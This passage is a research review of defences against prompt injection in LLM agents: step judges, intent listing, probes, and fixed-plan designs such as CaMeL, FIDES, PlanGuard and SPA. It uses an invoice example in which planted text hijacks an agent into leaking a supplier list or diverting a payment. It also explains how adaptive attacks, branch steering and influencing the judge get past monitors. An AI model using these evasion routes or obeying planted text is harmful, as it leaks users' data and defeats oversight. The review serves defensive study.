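All the observed plans came from a planning benchmark rather than an LLM agent, pursued a single goal, and had not been tampered with. No published study appears to have run a classical recogniser on LLM agents whose plans an attacker had manipulated. Such a study could use AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated workplace, messaging, banking and travel settings, and 629 attack cases. Researchers would have to write an action model for its tools and a list of candidate goals, then measure how often the recogniser stopped unmanipulated agents and how many tool calls before the damage it stopped manipulated ones.

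### Judging each step

Developers of defences have mostly used an LLM instead of a planner to judge what the agent is doing. In one part of *Agent-Sentry* (2026), an LLM judge reviews a high-risk tool call before it runs. The judge receives the user's request, the proposed call, and the source of each argument with an excerpt from that source. It then decides whether the call serves the user's goal or whether hidden instructions have hijacked the agent.

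This is the right question for plan manipulation, and it doesn't require a list of hostile goals. But the judge's instructions define an attack as text that addresses the agent and tells it what to do, which excludes a false statement about the bank's procedures. Because the judge reads the excerpt, an attacker can also write text to influence both the judge and the agent.

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) applies step-by-step judging to household robots. In one example, a robot pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table and later serves coffee in it, with harmless actions in between. PROTEA first removes irrelevant objects from the description of the home. An LLM then judges whether each action is malicious, given the actions so far and the current state of the home. If the action passes, another LLM call updates that state.

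The researchers took 750 ordinary plans from a household simulator and inserted 91 harmful behaviours to make malicious versions. They compared PROTEA with a simpler method in which the LLM reads the entire plan at once. Precision is the share of flagged plans that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious plans that the judge flagged.

| Judge | Precision, whole plan | Precision, PROTEA | Recall, whole plan | Recall, PROTEA |
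|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 81% | 94% | 92% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 75% | 86% | 86% |
| Grok-3-mini | 93% | 69% | 96% | 95% |

For these three models, checking each step produced more false alarms and caught no more attacks. The judges flagged harmless actions that looked like the start of something bad, such as walking towards a bin. Three other models had missed 21 to 49 percent of malicious plans when they read the whole plan, and PROTEA substantially improved their recall.

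If an LLM agent chooses one call at a time, its monitor has to work step by step and may be too suspicious in the same way. PROTEA's judge also isn't given the user's request. It checks for harm in general, which may be why it had the most trouble with plans that threw away keys, wallets or phones. Throwing things away is often legitimate, and so is emailing an attachment.

### Which text the model treats as an instruction

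Another method looks for the attack before the agent acts on it. In *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis*, Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) present IntentGuard, which gets a reasoning model to list the instructions it intends to follow. The defence has three stages:

1. It starts the model's reasoning with a sentence that leads into such a list, and asks for a revised list when the reasoning ends.
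2. It compares each listed instruction with passages of the input to find where the instruction came from.
3. If the source is untrusted, such as a web page or a tool result, it either asks the user to confirm or hides the passage and runs the model again.

IntentGuard doesn't raise an alarm over planted text that the model would have ignored anyway. In tests on AgentDojo and a web-browsing benchmark, it raised no alarms on runs without an attack.

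The method depends on the model giving an accurate list. In the AgentDojo tests, the model under attack carried out 10.9 percent of all instructions without listing them. It carried out 30.2 percent in total, so more than a third of the instructions it followed were missing from the list.

False facts are another difficulty. If the invoice falsely states that the bank needs the supplier list, the model may list "pay the invoice", which comes from the user, and infer on its own that it must send the supplier list. IntentGuard might still trace that step to the invoice if the wording is similar enough, but Kang and colleagues did not test such attacks.

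### Attackers who adapt

Detectors usually do well against the attacks their designers anticipated. Kang and colleagues tested several defences against AgentDojo's fixed attack templates and against an adaptive attack, in which an LLM keeps rewriting the planted text until it gets past the defence. The table gives attack success rates for an agent running on Qwen3-32B.

| Defence | Fixed templates | Adaptive attack |
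|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 72.3% |
| A prompt that separates instructions from data | 45.2% | 68.9% |
| PromptArmor | 25.9% | 65.9% |
| IntentGuard | 4.3% | 9.2% |

PromptArmor uses another LLM to find and remove planted text. It lowered the attack success rate by 21 percentage points against fixed templates, but by only 6 against the adaptive attack. A stronger model than the one tested might have been a better detector. IntentGuard resisted the adaptive attack much better, although the attack success rate against it also doubled, and its own designers carried out the attacks. They mention newer attacks that use reinforcement learning to write the planted text, but they did not test them.

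Published results generally overstate how well a detector will do once attackers can study it and try again. Detectors that read text are especially vulnerable because an attacker can phrase the same request in many ways. Recognisers that look only at actions leave less room for this, because the agent must make a call to send the supplier list out of the firm, however the attacker words the invoice. This advantage is theoretical until someone tests such a recogniser against an attacker who knows how it works.

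### Signals inside the model

A monitor with access to the model can read its internal activity as well as its actions. *Goal-Drift Probes* describes simple classifiers that do this for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, as it carries out household tasks in a text simulator. The classifiers predicted three steps in advance whether a run would fail, with an AUC of 0.989. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen failing run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On separately collected runs, the AUC was 0.88 to 0.91.

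These probes predict failure, but a manipulated agent may still complete the user's task, as the invoice agent does. Different kinds of failure also produced nearly the same signal, so the probe would not reveal what the agent was doing instead. A probe that identified the type of task the agent was working on, with a balanced accuracy of 83 percent, looks more useful for detecting attacks. A change in its output after the agent opened an invoice might reveal an added goal, but the study did not test this on hijacked agents.

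### Predicting harm from the first steps

To prevent a leak, a monitor has to detect the attack before the send call. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests this with 1,000 written sequences of 5 to 10 steps, half of which lead to an unethical act. In one, a university department publishes its admission criteria, adjusts their weights and discusses how well applicants fit with staff, to prepare for admitting candidates it has already chosen. The monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one and has to predict whether they lead to an unethical act, which makes the task a form of goal recognition with two candidate goals and no planner.

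The benchmark scores monitors by F1, which combines precision and recall. Because half the sequences are unethical, a monitor that flagged everything would score 0.667.

| Monitor | F1 |
|---|---|
| People | 0.907 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 |
| Probe on Llama 3.3 70B | 0.774 |
| GPT-4o | 0.613 |
| Three Qwen3Guard safety classifiers | 0.175 to 0.261 |

The safety classifiers did far worse than they would have by flagging everything, because they detect openly harmful content and these steps contain none. The human score is slightly inflated because the researchers excluded participants who scored below 0.3. GPT-5-mini scored 0.852, but it had also written the sequences.

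Extra reasoning made the Qwen3 models worse at recognizing unethical sequences of actions. The largest model's score fell from 0.796 to 0.588 when it reasoned before answering, and the share of unethical sequences it missed rose from 27 to 52 percent. When reasoning, it tended to assess each step separately or to trust anything that followed a formal procedure. PROTEA's stronger judges instead flagged isolated harmless steps as threats, so judging step by step can lead to both missed violations and false alarms.

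These sequences are synthetic, and each unethical one follows a hidden objective from the start. A hijacked agent begins with an honest goal and departs from it partway through, which leaves fewer suspicious steps to observe.

The half-and-half split also makes the task easier than real monitoring, where attacks are rare. *PreAct-Bench* therefore recalculates the results for a setting where 8 percent of sequences are unethical. Gemma3-27B had one of the best F1 scores, at 0.839, but only 35 percent of its alarms would be correct in that setting. That implies a false alarm rate of about 14 percent on ethical sequences. At that rate, if one invoice in 1,000 were hostile, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be genuine. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms in this test, so a firm could reasonably pause the agent at every alarm, but the model missed 31 percent of the unethical sequences.

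## Fixing the plan before the agent reads untrusted text, 2025 and 2026

In some defences, a planner commits to the steps using only the user's instruction, before any untrusted text arrives. The text can later fill in values, such as the amount on an invoice, but it can't add a step. These defences don't try to infer the agent's goal from its calls.

### Turning the request into a program

In April 2023 the software developer Simon Willison proposed an agent built from two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted text. The privileged model never sees that text and refers to it only by a name, much as a programmer refers to a variable.

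In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind identify a gap in this design. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's email address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address. An attacker who has tampered with the notes can make it return the attacker's own address, so the document goes to the attacker even though the plan is correct.

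Their system, CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), closes the gap by recording where every value came from. It trusts the user's request and assumes that an attacker may control the data the tools return. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) describe how it works:

1. The privileged model reads the request and writes a program in a restricted version of Python, in which each tool is a function.
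2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls itself.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people allowed to read it. A value derived from an untrusted email is also untrusted.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the tags on the arguments and allows or denies the call. The system can also ask the user to approve it.

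For the invoice, the program might look like this:

```
mailbox = open_mailbox()
invoice = read_invoice(mailbox)
name    = ask_quarantined("Who is the supplier?", invoice)
amount  = ask_quarantined("How much is due?", invoice)
record  = fetch_one_supplier(name)
pay(record.account, amount)
```

Only the quarantined model reads the invoice, and it can return only a name and an amount. An instruction to send out the supplier list has no effect, because the program contains no such step. The lie about the bank also fails, because the planner fixed the steps before the agent opened the invoice.

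*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) summarises earlier AgentDojo results as showing that CaMeL was much more secure than older defences, such as filtering the available tools, with a modest drop in completed tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026) used fixed and adaptive attacks to test CaMeL on more recent models, along with DRIFT, a defence that starts from a plan but can approve changes to it. Attack success rates against both defences were usually below 3 percent. The fixed attacks succeeded 50.4 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defence.

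*ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL is also much slower than defences that only filter text or adjust the prompt. Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. If the policies are too cautious, the system keeps asking for approval, and Willison worries that tired users will start approving everything.

### Hiding the text and labelling the data

FIDES, a planner by Costa and colleagues, keeps the usual one-call-at-a-time loop but controls what the model sees, so its plan is not strictly fixed. It gives each piece of data two labels, one for integrity (trusted or untrusted) and one for confidentiality (who may read it). Anything computed from several sources carries the restrictions of all of them. If Ana, Ben and Carl may read one document, and Ben, Carl and Dora another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both.

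When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. The planner can also open the variable, but the whole conversation then counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential calls such as payments. As a compromise, a firm might let the planner act on a yes-or-no answer from the quarantined model, because it carries so little information.

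A separate confidentiality rule lets a tool send data only to people listed as readers on the data's label. If the supplier list is for staff only, the invoice agent can't email it to an outsider, even if something manipulates the agent into trying.

Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives their count of successful attacks, which leaves out cases the benchmark misjudged. The last column averages the completion rates for the benchmark's four environments.

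| Planner | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary loop with policies | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES, policies off | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 50% |

The FIDES paper reports that FIDES completes 8 percent more tasks than a basic planner under the same policies. Its completion rate is 34 percentage points lower than that of an agent with no protection, but a stronger model reduces the loss. With OpenAI's o1 and the policies switched off, FIDES came within 6.3 percent of the ordinary loop, so much of the difficulty with GPT-4o lay in getting the model to handle variables properly.

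The zero also depends on accurate labels. In these tests, a data field counted as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A firm labelling its own data would not know in advance which fields attackers will use.

### Checking each call against a reference plan

CaMeL and FIDES replace the agent's planner. Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, leave the agent as it is and check its calls from outside. They assume that the attacker can plant text in anything the agent retrieves but can't change the user's instruction. A separate planner, which sees only that instruction and the tool definitions, lists the calls the task should need. PlanGuard then intercepts every call the agent tries to make:

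- If the call matches one on the list exactly, it goes ahead.
- If the tool is not on the list, PlanGuard blocks the call.
- If the tool is on the list but the arguments differ, an LLM decides whether the difference is harmless. It sees the user's instruction, the list, the call and the agent's stated reasoning.

Unlike *PlanFlip*'s detector, PlanGuard checks each call separately, so it blocks the invoice agent's send call, which isn't on the list.

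Gong and Deng used InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 attacks, and ran both the agent and PlanGuard on DeepSeek-V3.2. PlanGuard reduced the attack success rate from 72.8 percent to 0. The first figure is artificially high because they told the agent it must execute any command in a tool's output, so that the model's own resistance to attacks would not hide the effect of the defence. Without the LLM check, PlanGuard raised false alarms 27 percent of the time on one half of the benchmark and 38 percent on the other. The check lowered these rates to about 1 and 3 percent.

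Attack success was already 0 without the LLM check, so the experiment shows little about how well that check resists attack. InjecAgent has 17 user tools and 62 attacker tools, and comparing tool names is probably enough to separate most of them. Gong and Deng do not report how many tasks the agent completed. The benchmark would show little about that anyway, since its tasks average a single step, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026).

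### Keeping the protection from one request to the next

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) begins with a user who asks an agent to find an invoice and remember its details. The next day, the user says "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the planner then reads the stored invoice, an instruction hidden in the invoice can change the new plan.

SPA has the widest threat model of the four designs. The attacker may control web pages, documents, tool results, and some tools, including their descriptions. Only the user's requests and the firm's security settings are trusted.

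The planner runs once per request and writes a complete plan in a small language with six types of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, question a quarantined model, show something to the user, branch, and loop. Before anything runs, a checker works through the plan and predicts the label of every value. Data may flow from a source to a destination only if

C(source) ≤ C(destination) and I(source) ≥ I(destination)

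where C is the level of confidentiality and I the level of integrity. Secrets therefore can't reach a less protected place, and untrusted data can't influence an action that requires trusted data. The same rule covers decisions. If the plan makes a payment only when an email says something, the payment depends on that email and inherits its label. SPA rejects a plan that fails the check and doesn't let the planner try again, because an attacker could exploit repeated revisions.

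After each request, SPA stores the results with their labels and short descriptions. The planner for a later request sees the descriptions, such as "details of the supplier's invoice", but not the contents. SPA retrieves the contents only while the plan is running, and they are still marked as untrusted.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4-nano on AgentDojo and on a version of it that splits each task into several requests.

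| Setting | Tasks completed, one request | Attack success | Tasks completed, several requests | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan only | 53.0% | 0.4% | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| With label checks | 29.0% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 0.2% |
| With tool descriptions hidden | 14.1% | 0.0% | 12.6% | 0.0% |
| With both | 6.7% | 0.0% | 9.7% | 0.0% |

On single requests, the label checks prevented four successful attacks out of 949 and lowered the task completion rate by 24 percentage points. About 53 percent of runs stopped at the check, usually because the plan passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted data. The 0.2 percent in the table, about two runs, is probably a scoring error, because Girrens and Wang found two runs that the benchmark had counted as attacks although SPA had rejected the plan.

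Girrens and Wang give no figure for an undefended agent, so the low attack rates may partly reflect the model's own resistance. The attacks are also a weak test of memory. They plant instructions in tool results and, as Girrens and Wang acknowledge, were not designed to lie dormant between requests. Even when later planners were allowed to read the stored contents, only 0.6 percent of the attacks succeeded.

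### What a fixed plan leaves open

The CaMeL program above takes the bank account number from the firm's own supplier record. A planner could just as reasonably have written a program that uses the quarantined model to read the account number from the invoice. An attacker who changed that number would then receive the payment, even though every step of the plan would be legitimate.

The designs treat this case differently. CaMeL can stop the payment if someone has written a policy that requires a trusted account number. The rule that Costa and colleagues use to analyse FIDES accepts a call if trusted information led the model to choose it, even when the arguments come from untrusted text. The policies they tested did not check arguments, though they note that a firm could use stricter ones. Gong and Deng admit that PlanGuard cannot handle a request such as "Pay the bill in the email", because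 its planner is not given the email and so does not have the right account number.

If the payment tool requires trusted data, SPA refuses to pay at all. Taking the account from the supplier record would not help, because the agent looked up that record using a name from the untrusted invoice, so the record also counts as untrusted. This seems stricter than the risk warrants, since the worst an attacker could do with the name is divert the payment to another of the firm's real suppliers. If the user says "pay Acme's invoice", the name is trusted and so is the record. Only the amount is in doubt, and the firm could ask the user to confirm it.

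Tool descriptions are a different weakness because the planner reads them before it commits to a plan. If a malicious description of the single-supplier lookup required callers to first send the full list to some address for verification, the plan could include that step from the start. Costa and colleagues assume that descriptions are trustworthy, and PlanGuard's planner reads them too. SPA can hide the descriptions from its planner, which then invents the tools it needs, and another stage matches these to the real ones. The matching failed in about three quarters of runs, which explains the very low completion rates in the last two rows of the table. For now, a firm would find it more practical to review its tools before installing them.

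If a plan has branches, an attacker can influence which one the agent follows. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their planner can't see the screen, so it writes a program that covers whatever might be there. These programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with 4 for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. Foerster and colleagues showed that an attacker could choose among the branches, which they call "branch steering". For instance, a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement led the agent to follow its prepared routine for cookie notices and click through to the attacker's site.

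The smaller lie about the office tools could work in the same way. Suppose the invoice program includes a fallback that fetches all suppliers if the single-supplier lookup isn't working. An attacker can trigger the fallback with a false sentence in the invoice if the program uses the quarantined model to check whether the lookup is working, but not if it relies on the tool's own error message. Even then, the agent only gets the full list, because no branch of the program sends it anywhere.

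### Whether agents need to replan

Some tasks have steps that nobody can list in advance. Supporters of fixed plans and researchers who think agents have to replan disagree mainly about how common such tasks are.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) argue for fixed plans in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*. They argue that the ordinary agent loop is unsafe by design because it shows the model an attacker's text just as the model is choosing its next action. The loop is also wasteful, since the agent works out the same routine again every time it buys something or posts on a forum. They judged that programs written in advance could handle every task in WebArena, a benchmark set on simulated websites, and that for 81 percent of the tasks the program would not need to call an LLM while running.

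These figures come from an analysis of the tasks, not from running an agent. The analysis assumes that each website offers a complete set of well-described functions, such as "add to basket", in place of buttons to click. Piet and colleagues acknowledge that most don't. They also accept that open-ended exploration tasks need replanning, and want to reserve replanning for those tasks.

Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) argue against fixing the plan in advance in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*. A harmless problem, such as a missing software package, can make a fixed plan fail. An agent debugging a program can't know beforehand which files it will have to read or change. A fixed list of permitted actions has the same problem, because a new plan usually needs new permissions.

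Xiang and colleagues propose having an LLM approve changes to the plan without showing the planner raw text again. The LLM would see only a structured description of each change and answer a narrow question about it. A person would decide ambiguous cases, such as whether to install a package that a web page recommends. Xiang and colleagues say the central unsolved problem is telling a harmless change from a malicious one.

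They also think that benchmarks have made fixed plans look better than they are, since only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require replanning. Costa and colleagues' percentages imply that the right steps or answer depend on the data in about 20 of the 97. The two counts are compatible because a task can depend on data without requiring replanning. For example, if an agent is told to create a calendar event only if an email asks for a meeting, a program with one branch can do it.

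Li and colleagues built *AgentDyn* to test the harder cases. Each of its 60 tasks requires the agent to replan and includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as "please log in first" on a checkout page. The table gives their results with GPT-4o.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting (marks untrusted text for the model) | 55.0% | 27.6% |
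| PIGuard (filters out suspected attacks) | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL also completed no tasks with the three other models in the main comparison. Its perfect security score therefore means little here, because an agent that did nothing would have scored the same. But the benchmark contains only tasks that a fixed plan can't handle, so the result doesn't show how often such tasks arise. A firm would have to examine its own work to find out. Paying invoices is mostly a fixed routine, but resolving a disputed invoice probably isn't. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction based on performance, recommending full plans for highly structured sites and step-by-step planning for sites that change or reveal only part of their state.

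The two camps now disagree less. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026), which presents a fixed-plan web agent called Baya, reports that such agents do have to revise and repair failing plans, and that this is difficult to do securely.

*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) fixes the agent's plan one action at a time. At each step, the system covers the untrusted parts of the current screen, and the model writes a short program for choosing the next action. The program sets in advance which questions will be answered from the covered parts and how the answers may be used. If the task is to copy a customer's review into a product description, the review can determine what the agent types but not where it types it.

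In tests with three 2026 models, this agent completed 53.55 percent of 400 WebArena tasks, compared with 55.12 percent for an unprotected agent and 13.17 percent for the screen-based version of CaMeL. Replanning at every step recovered nearly all of the lost performance. Choudhary and colleagues ran these tests without attacks, so the argument for the system's security relies on a proof that assumes the system has correctly identified the untrusted parts of the screen.

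This approach would let the invoice agent recover from a failed lookup while preventing the invoice from supplying the explanation for the failure.

### Blocking a goal or exposing it

Goal recognition design also restricts an agent's actions in advance, but it does so to make the agent's choices reveal its goal, a property that Pozanco and colleagues call goal transparency. It leaves even the attacker's goal reachable, whereas a fixed plan is meant to make that goal unreachable. A fixed plan also needs no list of hostile goals, which is a big advantage when nobody can foresee them all. It applies to a single request, so it doesn't remove tools that other tasks need.

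The papers on FIDES, PlanGuard and SPA report attack success along with completed tasks or false alarms. None of them measures how many calls a hijacked agent makes before the hijack becomes apparent, and neither does *AgentDyn* in its tests of CaMeL. That number matters for PlanGuard, where the agent can still attempt any action, and for any agent that replans. It is hardly relevant to a program that can't depart from its steps.

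Worst-case distinctiveness (wcd) is the longest run of actions that fits two goals, and the invoice example shows what measuring it would add. PlanGuard's planner can list either of the two optimal ways to pay, and its design doesn't favour either. The table shows the latest point at which an agent that wastes no steps would make a call that isn't on the list.

| Calls on the list | What the attacker wants | Calls before the first unlisted one | First unlisted call |
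|---|---|---|---|
| Open, read, fetch one, pay | List sent | 2 | Fetch all suppliers |
| Open, read, fetch one, pay | Invoice paid and list sent | 2 | Fetch all suppliers |
| Open, read, fetch all, pay | List sent | 3 | Send list |
| Open, read, fetch all, pay | Invoice paid and list sent | 4 | Send list |

When the list includes the bulk fetch, the counts equal the wcd of the original tools. Replacing it with the single lookup makes the bulk fetch the first unlisted call, even if the agent wastes a step by first looking up one supplier and paying. This gives the firm the same warning as changing the payment tool would, without altering any software. A planner that compared its options this way would choose the single lookup, and PlanGuard would then block the bulk fetch before the agent held anything worth stealing.

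The earlier block helps when the later one might fail. If the user also wants a confirmation emailed to the supplier, and the agent uses one general email tool for everything, that tool has to be on the list. An LLM then has to judge whether the attachment is legitimate, and may be wrong. Blocking the bulk fetch leaves no supplier list to attach. A firm could calculate wcd for all its tools and common tasks before deploying an agent, and use the result to decide where a hard restriction is worth the inconvenience.

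The same calculation shows where early warning is impossible. Suppose "pay the supplier" and "pay the attacker's account" are two goals, and the account number is part of the payment action. Both plans start with opening the mailbox, reading the invoice and fetching the supplier's record, and first differ at the payment, so the wcd is 3. A recogniser that watches only the agent's actions can't detect the attack before the payment call, so the firm has to check the account number before the payment goes through.
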